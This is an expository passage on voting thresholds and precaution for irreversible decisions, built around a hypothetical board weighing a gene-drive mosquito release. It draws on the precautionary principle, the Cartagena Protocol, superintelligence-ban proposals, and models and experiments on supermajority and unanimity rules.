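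Steel also gives a historical reason to lean towards caution. He examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that regulators had often imposed no restrictions. Most of the restrictions they did impose were mild and easy to reverse, such as warning labels on American products containing saccharin. Slow responses to real dangers often led to serious and lasting harm. This is good evidence about chemicals and food additives but weaker evidence for the mosquito board, because withholding a way to prevent malaria could do far more harm than a warning label, and few case studies include the people whom a rejected technology would have saved.

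The precautionary principle doesn't break the tie when similar evidence suggests that either option could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a new mosquito-borne virus could kill millions, and the only gene drive that could stop it might also destroy fisheries that feed millions. If one danger meets the principle's definition of harm and standard of evidence, the other probably will too. The board would have to go back to comparing the likelihood and size of the two disasters.

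### When one mistake ends everything

Taleb and colleagues avoid Sunstein's objection by limiting precaution to *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the table to win it back. A risk of ruin that looks small also adds up with repetition. After *n* independent exposures to a one-in-10,000 chance, the probability of ruin is

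1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

which is about 1% after 100 exposures and 63% after 10,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. Because ruin lasts for ever, they also count its harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

The paper applies this principle to two technologies. The damage from a small amount of nuclear power is local, so governments can weigh its costs and benefits as usual. Genetically modified organisms can spread and breed with wild relatives, so they fall under the principle. A gene drive spreads by design, so the argument would presumably apply to it more strongly. Malaria is terrible but doesn't threaten all human life, so the principle would forbid releasing a gene drive to fight it but wouldn't forbid refusing to release one.

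The precautionary principle breaks the tie only if a gene drive could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues reserve the principle for outcomes such as the extinction of humanity or of all life on Earth. Losing one mosquito species would be irreversible, but nature would survive it, so the board would need some reason to think the damage could spread much further.

The argument from repetition also has limits. Other releases don't change a single release's one-in-10,000 chance of ruin. If many boards each accepted such a risk, the combined risk would be much larger, which is a good reason to count all their decisions together. But the combined risk approaches certainty only if the individual risks don't shrink quickly. If the first release had a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin and each new release were half as risky as the one before, the combined risk would never exceed one in 5,000.

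Infinite harm causes a further problem when both options could end in ruin. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so a one-in-a-million chance of ruin counts the same as a one-in-two chance. Taleb and colleagues answer that billions of years of natural variation have made some risks practically zero. They also warn that intervening to prevent one disaster can create another, so removing the cause of the threat is often wiser. This is sensible if people are causing the threat, but it offers little help against a natural pandemic that only a risky new technology could stop. The board could then choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, but on this view nobody can reliably estimate those chances.

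Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that modified crops are needed to prevent famine. They compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and point out that the United States was using over 40% of its corn to make ethanol. Their case depends on hunger having safer remedies. Malaria also has safer remedies, including nets and drugs, but it still kills hundreds of thousands of people each year. The board would have to show that more money for those remedies could achieve what the drive would.

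### People who have no vote

A tied vote among eight board members doesn't mean that the people who will live with the result would be evenly divided. Millions of them have no seat on the board, and many haven't been born. If they stand to lose much more from a bad release than from a mistaken refusal, the board might break the tie in their favour by refusing the release.

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes this kind of argument about climate change by comparing two mistakes. People might pay for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, or they might do too little and leave later generations on a planet where survival is very difficult. The wasted money would be a far smaller injustice, so McKinnon favours precaution even if nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. She also argues that people shouldn't impose on later generations conditions that they couldn't accept themselves.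 The philosopher Simon Caney adds that those who gain from risking a climate catastrophe are mostly not the people who would suffer from it.

Future people can also lose out when a benefit is forgone, however, and malaria is a clear case. Most of its victims are under five, so most of the people who will die of it ten years from now haven't been born yet. If deaths stayed near 600,000 a year, 30 million people would die over fifty years. A mistaken refusal would therefore do much more harm than wasting money. Caney's point is weaker here too, because many of the people facing the ecological risk would also be protected from malaria.

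Counting future people changes the odds of safety the board needs when the benefit and the harm last for different lengths of time. Suppose each generation gains 1 from a safe release and loses 20 from a dangerous one. If both effects last ten generations, the totals are 10 and 200, so the board still needs odds of 20 to 1. If a vaccine would end malaria after one generation anyway, the gain is only 1 and the board needs 200 to 1. If the ecological damage would heal after one generation but malaria would otherwise last for ten, the loss is only 20 and 2 to 1 is enough.

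Later generations can reverse a refusal but not a release. This favours refusal, though a later reversal doesn't help those who die in the meantime. It is also a stronger argument for a refusal that a later board can review than for a permanent ban.

### A treaty under which silence is not consent

*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty that governments adopted in Montreal in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, turns precaution into a procedure for trade in living modified organisms. The importing country must receive notice before the first shipment of an organism for release into the environment. It then has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. Under Article 10, failure to communicate a decision in time "shall not imply its consent". If the importing country's board is still split 4–4 over a shipment of modified mosquitoes on day 270,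 the shipment is not allowed in. Under the older US chemicals law, by contrast, a new substance could enter the market if the regulator didn't respond.

Article 10 also contains a clause much like Rio's, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't prevent a country from acting to avoid harm. That clause lets the country refuse an import whose risks are uncertain but doesn't require it to, so of the two rules, only the one about silence breaks a tie.

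An importing country can reverse the protective default by choosing to let a shipment proceed after at least 90 days without written consent. The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) also has a separate procedure for food, animal feed and crops for processing, which developing countries without their own rules can use. Under this procedure, a country's silence means neither consent nor refusal unless the country specifies otherwise, so a deadlock leaves the exporter without a clear answer.

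Countries can change a decision when new evidence of harm appears, and exporters can request a review if circumstances or the evidence change. The option to change a decision is much more useful for refusals than for approvals of gene drives, because a country can cancel future shipments but can't recall insects already released. The consent rule also covers only intentional shipments. A country that releases the mosquitoes on its own territory must notify and consult other countries if the insects may fly across the border and do serious harm there, but it doesn't need their consent.

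### Who decides when a prohibition can end?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a precautionary rule for superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists expects that development "will be done safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it.

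Because the statement requires both, a deadlock over either would keep the prohibition in place. But governments would first have to adopt the prohibition, and until they do, their failure to agree leaves companies free to continue.

The statement doesn't specify who decides whether its conditions are met. A 4–4 split on a panel clearly isn't a consensus, but a 6–2 split might be. A later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the conditions but requires consensus that development "can be done" safely, where the original has "will be done". The difference matters because scientists might agree that a patient developer could build superintelligence safely and still doubt that a company in a race would.

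These conditions caused much of the disagreement that Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The critic Dean Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence. He worried about waiting until someone had proved it safe, because he didn't see how existing research could continue in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, was surprised because he assumed that its drafters had added the conditions as a compromise. Max Tegmark replied to Ball that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

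Tegmark's reply is enough for a petition, but a rule that has to be enforced needs a specific threshold, as a child labour law needs an age limit. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone would then have to decide what level is acceptable, which is the kind of question that divides board members with different values.

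A bill in the US Congress does name a judge. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that Senator Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a new federal agency with a board of expert advisers. The pause would last until the agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models, so a deadlock over creating the agency would prolong it. The ban on superintelligence has no such conditions, and Congress would have to change the law to end it.

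In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that evaluators who work by arrangement with AI companies and apply limits those companies set can't reassure a rival company or government. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. Such an assembly could plausibly judge whether the public accepts superintelligence, but it would have to rely on experts to tell it whether scientists agree about safety.

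The mosquito board would face the same problem if it refused release "until the drive is shown to be safe". It could let an outside panel judge the evidence, but then it would need a rule for ties on that panel. If the board kept the decision, the applicants would bring new evidence to the same eight people, and the refusal would stand until at least one opponent changed sides.

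## Should an irreversible step need more than a simple majority?

On a board of eight that decides by simple majority, one member who changes sides can turn a tie into an irreversible release. The board could guard against this with a *supermajority rule*, which requires a set share of the votes larger than a simple majority. If release needed six votes, any three members would have a *veto*, the power of one member or a small minority to stop a decision.

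A veto comes at a price. Goodin and List prove that a voting rule can have any two of these properties but not all three:

- A minority can veto a decision.
- The rule treats both options alike.
- The vote is a tie only if the two camps are the same size.

For example, suppose any three members of the mosquito board can block a release. If the rule treats both options alike, any three members can also block a refusal. If the board splits 5–3 for release, the three opponents can block the release and the five supporters can block the refusal, so neither option wins even though a majority favors release.

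Most bodies that want a veto use a *one-sided* supermajority, under which release needs six votes and refusal takes effect otherwise. The political philosopher Brian Barry complained that the status quo couldn't win the required majority under such rules either. If the board votes 5–3 for release, the three votes against are enough to refuse it, half the number needed to approve it.

A *two-sided* supermajority requires six of eight votes to release and six to refuse. This treats both outcomes equally but leaves the board undecided at 5–3, 4–4 or 3–5. Those splits make up 182 of the 256 ways eight members can vote, compared with 70 ties under simple majority. If members are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the board would fail to decide in about 44% of cases. A large electorate requiring the same four-vote margin would almost never deadlock.

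For questions that a two-sided rule leaves open, Goodin and List suggest letting judges extrapolate from earlier decisions or, in a federation, letting each state decide for itself. Leaving the decision to each state would work badly for a gene drive because mosquitoes cross borders, so the most permissive state would decide for its neighbours. Under either approach, the board still needs a default until the judges or states decide.

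The stakes and the prior chance of danger can justify a one-sided rule, as the earlier calculations showed. Economists have found another justification, which is that voters may not yet know whether they will want the result. This applies even if everyone agrees about the danger.

### When voters don't know whether they will gain

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies a group that can take an irreversible step now or vote on it again later. For example, nine coastal districts could be deciding whether to open a shared stretch of seabed to mining. In each of two years, a district is equally likely to gain or lose from the mine, and its result in the first year doesn't affect its result in the second. Before each vote, districts learn whether they would gain or lose that year. If they approve the mine in the first year, it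 operates in both years and nobody can stop it. Otherwise, they vote again in the second year under the same threshold.

In Messner and Polborn's benchmark, proposals range evenly from very good to very bad, and simple majority would be the best rule if the first vote were final. Adding the second vote raises the best threshold to between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, apart from rounding, so the nine districts would need six votes.

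The threshold matters in the first year because it affects what districts expect in the second year. For example, one mine might give winners 85 a year and cost losers 15, while another might give winners 23 and cost losers 77.

| Mine | District deciding how to vote | Value of opening now | Value of waiting if five votes are enough | Value of waiting if six are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners gain 85, losers lose 15 | One that loses this year | 20 | 24 | 14 |
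| Winners gain 23, losers lose 77 | One that gains this year | −4 | −7 | −1 |

A higher threshold can speed up a good project. An unlucky district loses 15 from the good mine this year but gains an average of 35 next year, so opening now is worth 20 to it. If five votes are enough, the district does better by voting no, avoiding this year's loss and counting on the mine to pass next year. The mine then opens at once only if at least five districts gain this year, and the chance of that is one-half. If six votes are needed, the mine is less likely to pass next year, so waiting is worth less. Even the unlucky districts then vote yes, and the mine opens immediately with nine votes.

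The bad mine has the opposite problem. A district that gains 23 this year expects to lose 27 next year, so it would rather the mine never opened. But under the five-vote rule, other districts may open it next year, when this district could be among the losers. So it votes yes despite the expected loss, because waiting looks worse. Under the six-vote rule, that danger is smaller, so the district votes no.

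Proposals that come back for another vote should also face a stricter test, because the best proposals pass at the first vote and those that come back are worse than average. In the benchmark, simple majority does worse than every higher threshold, including unanimity.

The second vote can also leave the whole group worse off, because some members will use the option to wait against the others. One person deciding alone never loses by having that option, since they can ignore it. Suppose a third mine gives winners 20 a year and costs losers 80. In a single final vote, all nine districts would reject it, since even this year's winners expect a loss overall. If the mine comes back next year under simple majority, there is a one-half chance that at least five districts will gain and vote to open it. The average district expects to lose about 8 from the second vote.

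Messner and Polborn find that this outweighs the benefits of waiting in their benchmark. For groups of more than five, one final vote by simple majority does better on average than two votes under the best threshold. This complicates the earlier argument for delay, because waiting is less valuable if next year's majority will use what the group learns for its own benefit rather than everyone's. But a group can't easily promise that a rejection will be final, and Messner and Polborn assume that today's voters can't bind tomorrow's.

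The result holds under some changes to the model. If the chance that the group can later undo the project without cost is 50% or less, the best threshold for groups of at least 31 lies between 7/11 and three quarters. However, the best threshold falls towards a simple majority as this year's interests better predict next year's. That is a serious limitation for seabed mining, since a district that depends on fishing will probably lose every year. Voters also can't pay each other in the model. If they could, and everyone's gains and losses were visible, the winners could buy the losers' consent whenever a mine did more good than harm, and the threshold would hardly matter.

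### When the same question comes back every year

*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) considers a large electorate that votes repeatedly between a reversible option and an irreversible one. Its main example, Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, required only a simple majority, while Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum required 55%.

Suppose a country votes every year on releasing the mosquitoes. In any year, a person gets 1/2 without a release. With one, they get 1 if it helps them that year and 0 if it hurts them. Let *p* now be the share of people a release would help this year, which is higher when malaria is worse. Everyone knows *p* before voting, but nobody knows how they will fare in later years.

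The *discount factor*, δ, is how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. Let *V*<sub>L</sub> be the average person's value of entering next year with the mosquitoes released, and *V*<sub>R</sub> the value of entering it with the choice still open. Releasing now is worth *p* + δ*V*<sub>L</sub>, and refusing is worth 1/2 + δ*V*<sub>R</sub>. Release is therefore better for the average person only if *p* is at least

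*p*\* = 1/2 + Δ\*, where Δ\* = δ(*V*<sub>R</sub> − *V*<sub>L</sub>)

Here Δ\* is the option value of refusing. To find it, look one year ahead. If next year's share is above the cutoff, the country will release the mosquitoes anyway, and having refused this year makes no difference from then on. If the share is below the cutoff, the country will be better off by *p*\* − *p* for not having released them. So

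Δ\* = δ × the average of max(0, *p*\* − *p*)

If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is *p*\*²/2. Solving *p*\* = 1/2 + δ*p*\*²/2 gives

*p*\* = 1/(1 + √(1 − δ))

An irreversible step should need more support when people care more about the future. The cutoff is about 59% at a discount factor of 0.5, 76% at 0.9 and 91% at 0.99.

Voters won't apply this cutoff themselves, so the voting rule has to impose it. Someone whom release would help gains 1/2 this year, which exceeds the option value of about 0.26 at a discount factor of 0.9, so that person votes yes. Everyone whom release would hurt votes no. Under simple majority, the group therefore releases the mosquitoes as soon as *p* reaches 50%.

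### How voters can rush into something nobody wants

Moldovanu and Rosar's most surprising result concerns steps that the country should never take. Suppose there are three kinds of year.

| Kind of year | How often it occurs | Share whom release helps | Average effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60% | 30% | −0.2 |
| Bad | 30% | 60% | +0.1 |
| Very bad | 10% | 80% | +0.3 |

Over time, release makes the average person worse off by 0.06 a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, all later years together count 19 times as much as this one, so the future loss is 1.14. Even someone who gains 1/2 this year would rather the country never released the mosquitoes.

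But that person can't choose "never" alone. If they expect everyone else to vote according to this year's interests, refusing now only delays the release until the next bad or very bad year. The delay spares them the release's effects during the quiet years in between, which is worth about 0.27. This is less than the 1/2 they gain by releasing now, so they vote yes. If others reason the same way, a majority releases the mosquitoes in the first bad year, although every voter would have preferred a permanent refusal.

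The same voters would all vote no if they expected the refusal to last. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and a simple majority requirement does not rule out the harmful one.

A two-thirds threshold does rule it out in this example. Release would have to wait for a very bad year, which comes once in ten years on average. Refusing now would be worth about 0.59 because it would avoid so many quiet years, even to someone who expected everyone else to vote according to this year's interests. Since that is more than 1/2, this year's winners vote no.

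Under simple majority, voters can rush into an irreversible step. Freer and colleagues studied the opposite case, where voters could still abandon a trial and, in theory, would do so too early. Simple majority can therefore be too hasty or too timid, depending on which decision the voters can reverse.

Setting the threshold too low can also do far more harm than setting it too high. If the country rushes into a harmful release, the losses continue for ever, and their total grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. In the example, the future loss rises from 1.14 at a discount factor of 0.95 to 5.94 at 0.99. If release would usually help most people but the threshold is too high, voters who lose this year begin to vote yes, because they would rather accept one bad year than wait many years for a good change. As the discount factor approaches 1, the loss from the excessive threshold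 approaches a limit below 1, where 1 is twice what a winner gains in a year.

That reassurance holds only if opponents change their votes when delay becomes harmful. A board member who opposes gene drives on principle wouldn't, and neither would one whose district has no malaria.

Moldovanu and Rosar also propose a rule under which either option becomes permanent if it wins by a set margin, and otherwise the country votes again the next year. They took the idea from the Brexit campaigner Nigel Farage, who said before the referendum that a 52–48 win for Remain would be "unfinished business" but that a two-thirds win would end the matter.

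In the example, this rule prevents the rush whatever margin the vote requires. Next year has a 60% chance of being quiet, and a vote in a quiet year could make refusal permanent. This raises the value of refusing now to about 0.76, so this year's winners vote no. The country no longer relies on a high threshold to prevent the worst outcome, so the exact threshold matters less. But if release is sometimes the right choice, the country still needs the right threshold to release the mosquitoes at the right time.

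The rule works only if the country can make a refusal permanent, which few legislatures can do. A permanent refusal would also be a strange promise to make about a developing technology, because the country couldn't accept a safer gene drive ten years later and would lose the option value that made refusal attractive. The rule also isn't quite as even-handed as it looks, because the mosquitoes stay in the laboratory while the repeat votes continue.

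### What a threshold does to the discussion

In these models, evidence arrives on a fixed schedule, but a real board also decides when to stop looking for it. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) describes a group whose members see the same evidence as it arrives. At any moment, each member can vote for either option or wait, and the discussion ends when one option has enough votes.

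They show that a single very impatient member can end the discussion almost at once under majority rule. Suppose that on a panel of three, one member leans towards release, one leans towards refusal, and the third, who is very impatient, will back whichever option looks better today. The member who leans towards release would like more evidence, but one discouraging result would send the impatient member to the other side, so it is safer to vote now, while the two agree. When the evidence favours refusal, the member who leans that way has the same reason to hurry.

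A supermajority rule on a larger panel stops one impatient member from tipping the result. One very patient member can hold up the discussion forever only if the rule requires unanimity. Supermajority rules tend to make groups deliberate for too long, but Chan and Suen give an example in which nearly everyone prefers that to deciding too early. They don't recommend supermajorities for every group, because most members prefer majority rule if they differ only in what they want or only in how patient they are.

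Chan and Suen later merged this work with a paper by Alessandro Lizzeri and Leeat Yariv. The combined article, *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018), finds that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, but that the members of a balanced committee would all rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop deliberating than require unanimity. The mosquito board could let its chair decide when the evidence was complete without giving the chair a casting vote. Six members would still have to approve a release.

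Discussion can also make the threshold less important. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in the laboratory. The three rules produced clearly different results when group members couldn't talk to each other. Allowing them to talk reduced those differences and led to better decisions under every rule.

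### What a threshold does to the votes

Experiments suggest that if a board raises its threshold from five votes to six, its members will change how they vote. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, begins with a venture capital firm, Draper Fisher Jurvetson, which thought it was rejecting too many good companies. The firm let any one partner approve an investment, and the partners became much less willing to vote yes.

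Piezunka and Schilke asked 351 people, in groups meant to have five members, to vote on whether to invest in nine start-ups. People voted yes on an average of 3.74 start-ups when the group needed one yes vote to invest, 4.22 when it needed two, and 4.65 when it needed three. In another experiment, people voted yes more often when one no vote could veto an investment than when it took three.

A likely explanation is that people consider when their own vote would matter. If one yes vote is enough, a member's yes decides the result only when all their colleagues have voted no, which suggests the step is a bad idea. If three are needed, it decides the result only when exactly two colleagues have also voted yes.

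This behaviour partly offsets a higher threshold. Suppose the votes in a group of five are independent and have the same chance of being yes for every company. If people voted as before, raising the requirement from one yes vote to three would cut the approval rate from 93% to 34%. With the votes people actually cast, the rate would fall only to about 53%. Letting groups talk before voting weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

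For the mosquito board, a 6–2 vote may therefore be weaker evidence of safety under a six-vote rule than under a five-vote rule. *Moral Transgressions by Groups* (2020) reports the same pattern in groups of three, whose members voted for a moral transgression more often when it needed more votes. A higher threshold can make each supporter feel less responsible, which is worrying if the board adopted it to make people more careful.

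The prospect of reaching no decision can also change votes. *Pivotal voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) studied 1,960 Louisiana jury trials from a period when ten of twelve jurors had to agree on a verdict. Fewer than 1% of juries ended with nine votes to convict, while 17% ended with exactly ten. This suggests that jurors changed their votes to avoid a hung jury. But a jury with nine votes has a reason to keep talking and one with ten can stop, so the pattern could arise even if jurors changed their minds only because of the evidence.

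Davenport and Winet's experiments are more convincing. In one, 261 participants learned that a player had kept 80 cents of a dollar and given away 20, and that two of three fellow judges wanted to punish him. When the participant's vote could complete a decision, 60% voted to punish, compared with 40% when the group would fail to decide regardless. In a larger experiment, people whose votes could complete a decision also came to think the player deserved more punishment. No such effect appeared when the majority wanted to acquit.

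A member of the mosquito board who sees five votes for release might feel the same pressure to cast the sixth. The pressure could be weaker than in the experiment, where a group that failed to reach a verdict had to pass the case to another group. Under a one-sided rule, five votes mean the release is refused, so nobody needs to vote yes just to reach a decision. Davenport and Winet suggest hiding the running count, which the board could do with a secret simultaneous ballot.

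In *Are groups more likely to defer choice than their members?*, White, Hafenbrädl and colleagues (2011) found that small groups put off choices more often than their members would alone. A board might therefore delay when split 4–4, then hurry at 5–3, when one more vote would settle the decision.

Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Voting as a War of Attrition*, study committees that need a supermajority and whose members lose something for as long as they disagree. Members who care more hold out longer, so delay can reveal how strongly they feel, and the committee may make the correct choice more often than it would by simple majority. But this works only if the members holding out are themselves harmed by the delay. On the mosquito board, delay mostly harms people with malaria, so a member's stubbornness is weak evidence of how much is at stake.

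### Is a higher threshold undemocratic?

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules fail to treat people with equal respect. A democracy should presume its citizens' judgments are equally good, and a rule that lets three votes defeat five gives some of them more weight. She also thinks such rules are too crude to protect the vulnerable, because any large enough minority can use them. In the US Senate, for example, opponents of civil rights laws used the filibuster, which takes a three-fifths vote to end.

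One of her examples is a 2005 referendum in British Columbia. A citizens' assembly had spent months studying the province's voting system and proposed a new one. The proposal won in 77 of 79 districts and received 57.7% of the vote, but it failed because it needed 60%.

A higher threshold gives opponents more weight in today's vote, but the strongest argument for it is that it stops a simple majority from making a decision that later majorities can't reverse. British Columbia could vote on its electoral system again, so the losing side could still try to persuade people. If the mosquito board approves a release by 5–3, neither the three opponents nor anyone who joins the board later will get another chance to prevent it.

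Schwartzberg accepts that a bias toward one outcome can be justified in a few cases, such as criminal juries, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. An irreversible release could be another such case if a harmful release would be much worse than a mistaken refusal, but people who live with malaria may well reject that comparison.

She would rather improve majority decisions by giving people time to deliberate. The board could require two majority votes a year apart, with a public hearing in between. Every member would have an equal vote each time, and a brief swing in opinion wouldn't be enough to approve release. The procedure would still favour refusal, since opponents would need to block only one of the two votes.

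Another objection is that majority rule protects minorities better than a supermajority does, because losers can form a new majority and overturn a bad decision. Suppose three camps on the board have three, three and two members, and each wants different conditions attached to a trial. If five votes are enough, any two camps can pass a proposal together, so even the smallest has bargaining power. If six are needed, only the two larger camps can do so, and the smallest loses that power.

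This is a good argument against supermajorities for reversible trials. It also applies to refusals, because if the threshold is six, a minority that suffers from malaria needs more allies to change a refusal. But it fails for release, since no new majority can recall the insects. It therefore supports a high threshold for the irreversible step and a simple majority for all related decisions, including whether to fund studies and whether to run or stop caged trials.

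A board can't assume that its members will pick the right threshold. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* describes an experiment in which groups of five chose a voting rule before they knew how much each member would gain or lose from a change. The groups raised the threshold when a minority might lose heavily, but not by enough, and the mistake was costly.

### A danger that everyone shares

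Neither Messner and Polborn nor Moldovanu and Rosar model the board's main worry about a gene drive, which is the possibility of a catastrophe that would harm supporters and opponents alike. Their voters don't know whether they personally will gain from the step, but they do know how good it is on average.

Adding even a small shared risk changes the answer. Return to the country where *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that release might also cause an immediate disaster. If *D* is the expected loss per person, the cutoff becomes

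*p*\* = 1/2 + (1 − δ)*D* + δ*p*\*²/2

Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 50 for everyone, a hundred times what a winner gains in a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 0.5% chance of disaster raises the cutoff from 76% to 85%, and a 1% chance raises it to 100%. Few experts on a new technology could tell those two probabilities apart, yet the difference determines whether release needs broad support or must help everybody. A body that deals with catastrophic risks therefore can't simply copy figures such as 64% or 76% into its rules.

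In Chan and Suen's model, committee members are uncertain about a fact that affects all of them, but their two options are equally final and the worst outcome is that the group gains nothing. The model can so explain why a committee stops looking for evidence too soon, but not how much evidence it should require before risking a disaster.

A supermajority also doesn't protect against errors that members share. If all eight members trust the same faulty forecast, the vote will be 8–0 and pass any threshold. The board could therefore gain more from asking an independent team for a second forecast than from raising the threshold from six votes to seven.

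## What if one member can block the group, or act without it?

A board that keeps raising its threshold eventually requires all eight votes. Every member then has a veto, so the most reluctant one decides. At the other extreme, the board cannot stop its members from acting alone, and the decision falls to the most eager member because anyone who wants to release the mosquitoes can do so.

### Why unanimity can let mistakes through

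A unanimity rule lets one worried member prevent an irreversible step, but it can also lead members to vote against their own reading of the evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how this can happen in a model of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A single vote to acquit stops a conviction, so a juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes guilty. A juror who leans towards innocence should therefore ask what to believe if all the others have seen reason to convict. In that case the defendant may well be guilty, so the juror votes to convict despite their own doubts.

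The same can happen on the mosquito board. Its usual figures are a 10% prior chance of danger, a loss of 20 against a gain of 1, and members who are each right 70% of the time. Suppose one member has found evidence of danger. Her vote matters only if the other seven support release. If those seven are following their own evidence, there are seven findings of safety against her one of danger, a margin of six. The odds of safety are then about 1,450 to 1, far above the 20 to 1 she needs, so she should vote for release.

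If everyone reasons like this, however, all eight vote yes whatever they have found, and the seven other votes tell her nothing. The model settles somewhere in between. Members with evidence of safety always vote yes. Members with evidence of danger vote yes a fraction *x* of the time, where *x* makes them indifferent between the two votes:

9 × (3/7) × ((0.7 + 0.3*x*)/(0.3 + 0.7*x*))^7 = 20

This gives an *x* of about 55%, so members who have seen evidence of danger hide it more often than not.

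| Board | Votes needed | Dangerous drives approved | Safe drives refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 members | 5 | 5.8% | 19% |
| 8 members | 8 | 4.7% | 69% |
| 20 members | 11 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 20 members | 20 | 5.3% | 70% |

On the board of eight, unanimity prevents few dangerous releases and blocks most of the safe ones. On the board of twenty, it prevents fewer dangerous releases than a simple majority does and blocks more safe ones. The larger unanimous board also approves dangerous drives slightly more often than the smaller one, which matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that a bigger jury may convict more innocent people.

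Real people may not work through this reasoning. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, using groups of three and six in which each member received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that people whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were 36% and 48%. Many people therefore do vote against their own evidence under unanimity, though fewer in the larger groups than predicted.

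That shortfall had a large effect on the verdicts. The theory predicted that wrongful convictions would rise from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six, but the larger groups convicted fewer innocent defendants. A group of six needs all six votes to convict, so a modest increase in each member's willingness to acquit makes a conviction much less likely. The experiment supports the warning that requiring unanimity changes how people vote, but not the stronger claim that it produces more of the errors it is meant to prevent.

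Discussion can also help. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added communication and mistrials to the model. As Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) explain in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, he found that members can pool their evidence fully if they talk first and want very similar things. They can also do so without talking if both verdicts require unanimity and a hung jury does no harm, although they may have to vote repeatedly. The mosquito board may meet neither condition, because members who disagree about how much risk to accept have a reason to slant what they tell each other, and more people catch malaria while the board votes again.

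### A no vote that isn't a veto

Under unanimity, a member with mild doubts can only consent or block the release. Bouton and colleagues propose letting members vote yes, no or veto. The release goes ahead if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. A member can then vote no to report bad news without deciding the matter alone.

In their example, three people judge a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each has a clue that is right two times in three. If all three want the same thing, they should adopt the reform when at least two clues favour it. Under unanimity, they make the right choice given their clues about 88% of the time. Under majority voting with a separate veto, they always do, because people with a bad clue can vote no without vetoing. A member who would lose from the reform whatever its merits blocks it under either rule, so replacing unanimity doesn't remove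 anyone's protection. Bouton and colleagues tested the rules in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) and found that majority voting with a veto also did better in the experiments.

The UN Security Council already works roughly like this. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass.

The rule leaves each member to decide when a doubt is serious enough for a veto. Suppose seven members of the mosquito board have found evidence of safety at the usual 70% accuracy. The eighth should override them only if her evidence is at least 170 times as likely to appear if the drive is dangerous as if it is safe. A laboratory result showing the drive spreading into a protected species might be that strong, but an unfavourable computer forecast would not be. If members veto over every doubt, the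 board is effectively back to unanimity. This happens in a second equilibrium of Bouton and colleagues' model, though they consider it a less believable prediction of how people would act.

### Bargaining with a veto, and waiting too long

A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. *Veto power in committees* reports an experiment in which one or more members could block a decision but couldn't force one through. Committees with a veto holder took longer to decide and reached less consensus. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one, and veto holders had considerably more power when making proposals. A board that introduces vetoes to guard against danger should therefore expect members to use them to get other things they want.

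Delay can be beneficial in itself. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, studies a committee whose two factions must both agree to a project. Both will pay for it, but only one will benefit, and nobody knows which. The factions may learn this at any moment, and the one that won't benefit will then block the project for good. They can agree only while each has a reasonable chance of benefiting.

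For example, suppose the north and south of a region would each pay 0.2 towards a mosquito programme worth 1 to whichever half has the right species. The north has a 60% chance of being that half. Surveys could confirm the species at any time in the north but never in the south. If both agree to the programme today, the north expects a net gain of 0.4 and the south 0.2.

Each month without a discovery makes the south more likely to win, so the south delays agreement until the north's chance of winning has fallen to 20%, the lowest at which the north will still agree. Even if delay does no harm in itself, there is a 50% chance that a discovery in the north will end the programme before they agree. Waiting raises the south's expected gain to 0.3, but it reduces the north's to zero and halves the total.

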